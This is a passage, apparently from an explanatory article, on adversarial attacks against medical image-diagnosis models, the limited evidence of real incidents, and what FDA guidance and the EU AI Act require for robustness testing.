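This makes attacks more plausible but weakens the case for choosing a model by its PGD score. According to the 2019 article, adding calculated noise to an image would be overt fraud, so doctors who avoid obvious fraud would presumably avoid PGD. A doctor who instead chooses among several photographs doesn't need gradients. If each photograph of a harmless mole had an independent 10% chance of a "malignant" result, a doctor who took ten would have a 65% chance of getting at least one. The real chance would be lower because photographs of the same mole are not independent. An insurer worried about this should still test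 how consistent a model's results are across repeated photographs.

Fraudsters could also generate convincing signs of disease in an image instead of hiding a small perturbation in it. *Jekyll* (2021) studies attacks on image-based diagnosis that use generative models. A model that withstands changes of a few grey levels may still fail on a fake that alters the visible anatomy.

In *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*, Slee (2019) objected to treating doctors as the likely attackers. A doctor may alter an input to correct a model's mistake, and when the true diagnosis is uncertain, nobody can reliably distinguish this workaround from an attack. A model that resists manipulation would also resist these corrections. This is a drawback only if the doctor cannot overrule the model, as when an insurer's model has the final word.

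Slee also criticised the 2019 article's main safeguard, storing a hash, or short digital fingerprint, of each image when the camera takes it. Any later change to the file would produce a different hash. In Slee's view, hashing would stop workarounds along with fraud and favour insurers over doctors. It also wouldn't catch a patch on the lens, because the original image would already contain the pattern. But for attacks that alter stored files, hashing protects every model equally and doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images. A hospital with such a system would have less reason to pay for a robust model.

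There is very little evidence that anyone carries out these attacks. In March 2019, Finlayson and colleagues wrote that sophisticated adversarial attacks had not yet been found in health care, and the Berkman Klein Center (2019) wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". At the time, Finlayson knew of no insurer or regulator that used image models for approvals, and thought attacks intended to hurt patients unlikely. The medical comparisons since then have all used attacks that researchers made themselves, and none documents a real incident. Nobody has a measured value of $q$ to put into the calculation, and the lack of reports doesn't show that the rate is zero, because attacks that nobody can see may go unreported.

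Finlayson considered adversarial attacks "nowhere close" to the biggest concern about machine learning in health care, and ranked changes in patients or equipment, bias and overdiagnosis above them. A hospital choosing between two models should therefore give more weight to how they perform on its own recent images than to a difference in their adversarial robustness.

### What regulators require

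FDA's guidance on AI-enabled devices was still a draft in October 2026, and its recommendations aren't binding. FDA had put the final version on its lower-priority list for fiscal 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reported that the final version is now among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

The draft's cybersecurity section lists "model evasion", in which attackers craft or modify inputs to make a model misclassify them. FDA asks manufacturers to explain how their testing addresses the risks to the model, and names two tests as a minimum:

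- Fuzz testing feeds the software malformed inputs to see whether it fails.
- Penetration testing has people try to break into the system.

Neither fuzz testing nor penetration testing necessarily measures adversarial robustness. An image altered by PGD is a valid file, so fuzz testing could miss the problem. Penetration testers could include adversarial images, but the draft doesn't require them to.

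FDA suggests that manufacturers consider adversarial training and strict input checks to counter model evasion. It warns that adversarial training can reduce accuracy and asks manufacturers to explain how they manage the trade-off. In the validation section, it separately recommends testing robustness to "reasonably foreseeable changes in input data" where the risk justifies it. Neither section specifies an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum robust accuracy.

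For general cybersecurity advice, the draft refers to a 2023 guidance that FDA has since replaced. The current version is FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), which is final but also non-binding. Industry guidance covers machine learning in more detail. According to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, AAMI CR515 helps manufacturers identify threats to a model and assess how each could affect patients.

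Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, their protections must include measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. The article sets no test or threshold, and leaves benchmarks and measurement methods to be developed later. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so buyers need to check which dates now apply.

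A supplier could therefore carry out both of FDA's minimum tests without running PGD. A hospital that wants to use robustness as a tie-breaker should ask which attacks the supplier ran, how large the perturbations could be and how many steps the attacks used. It should also ask how the exact version on sale scored on clean and attacked images.
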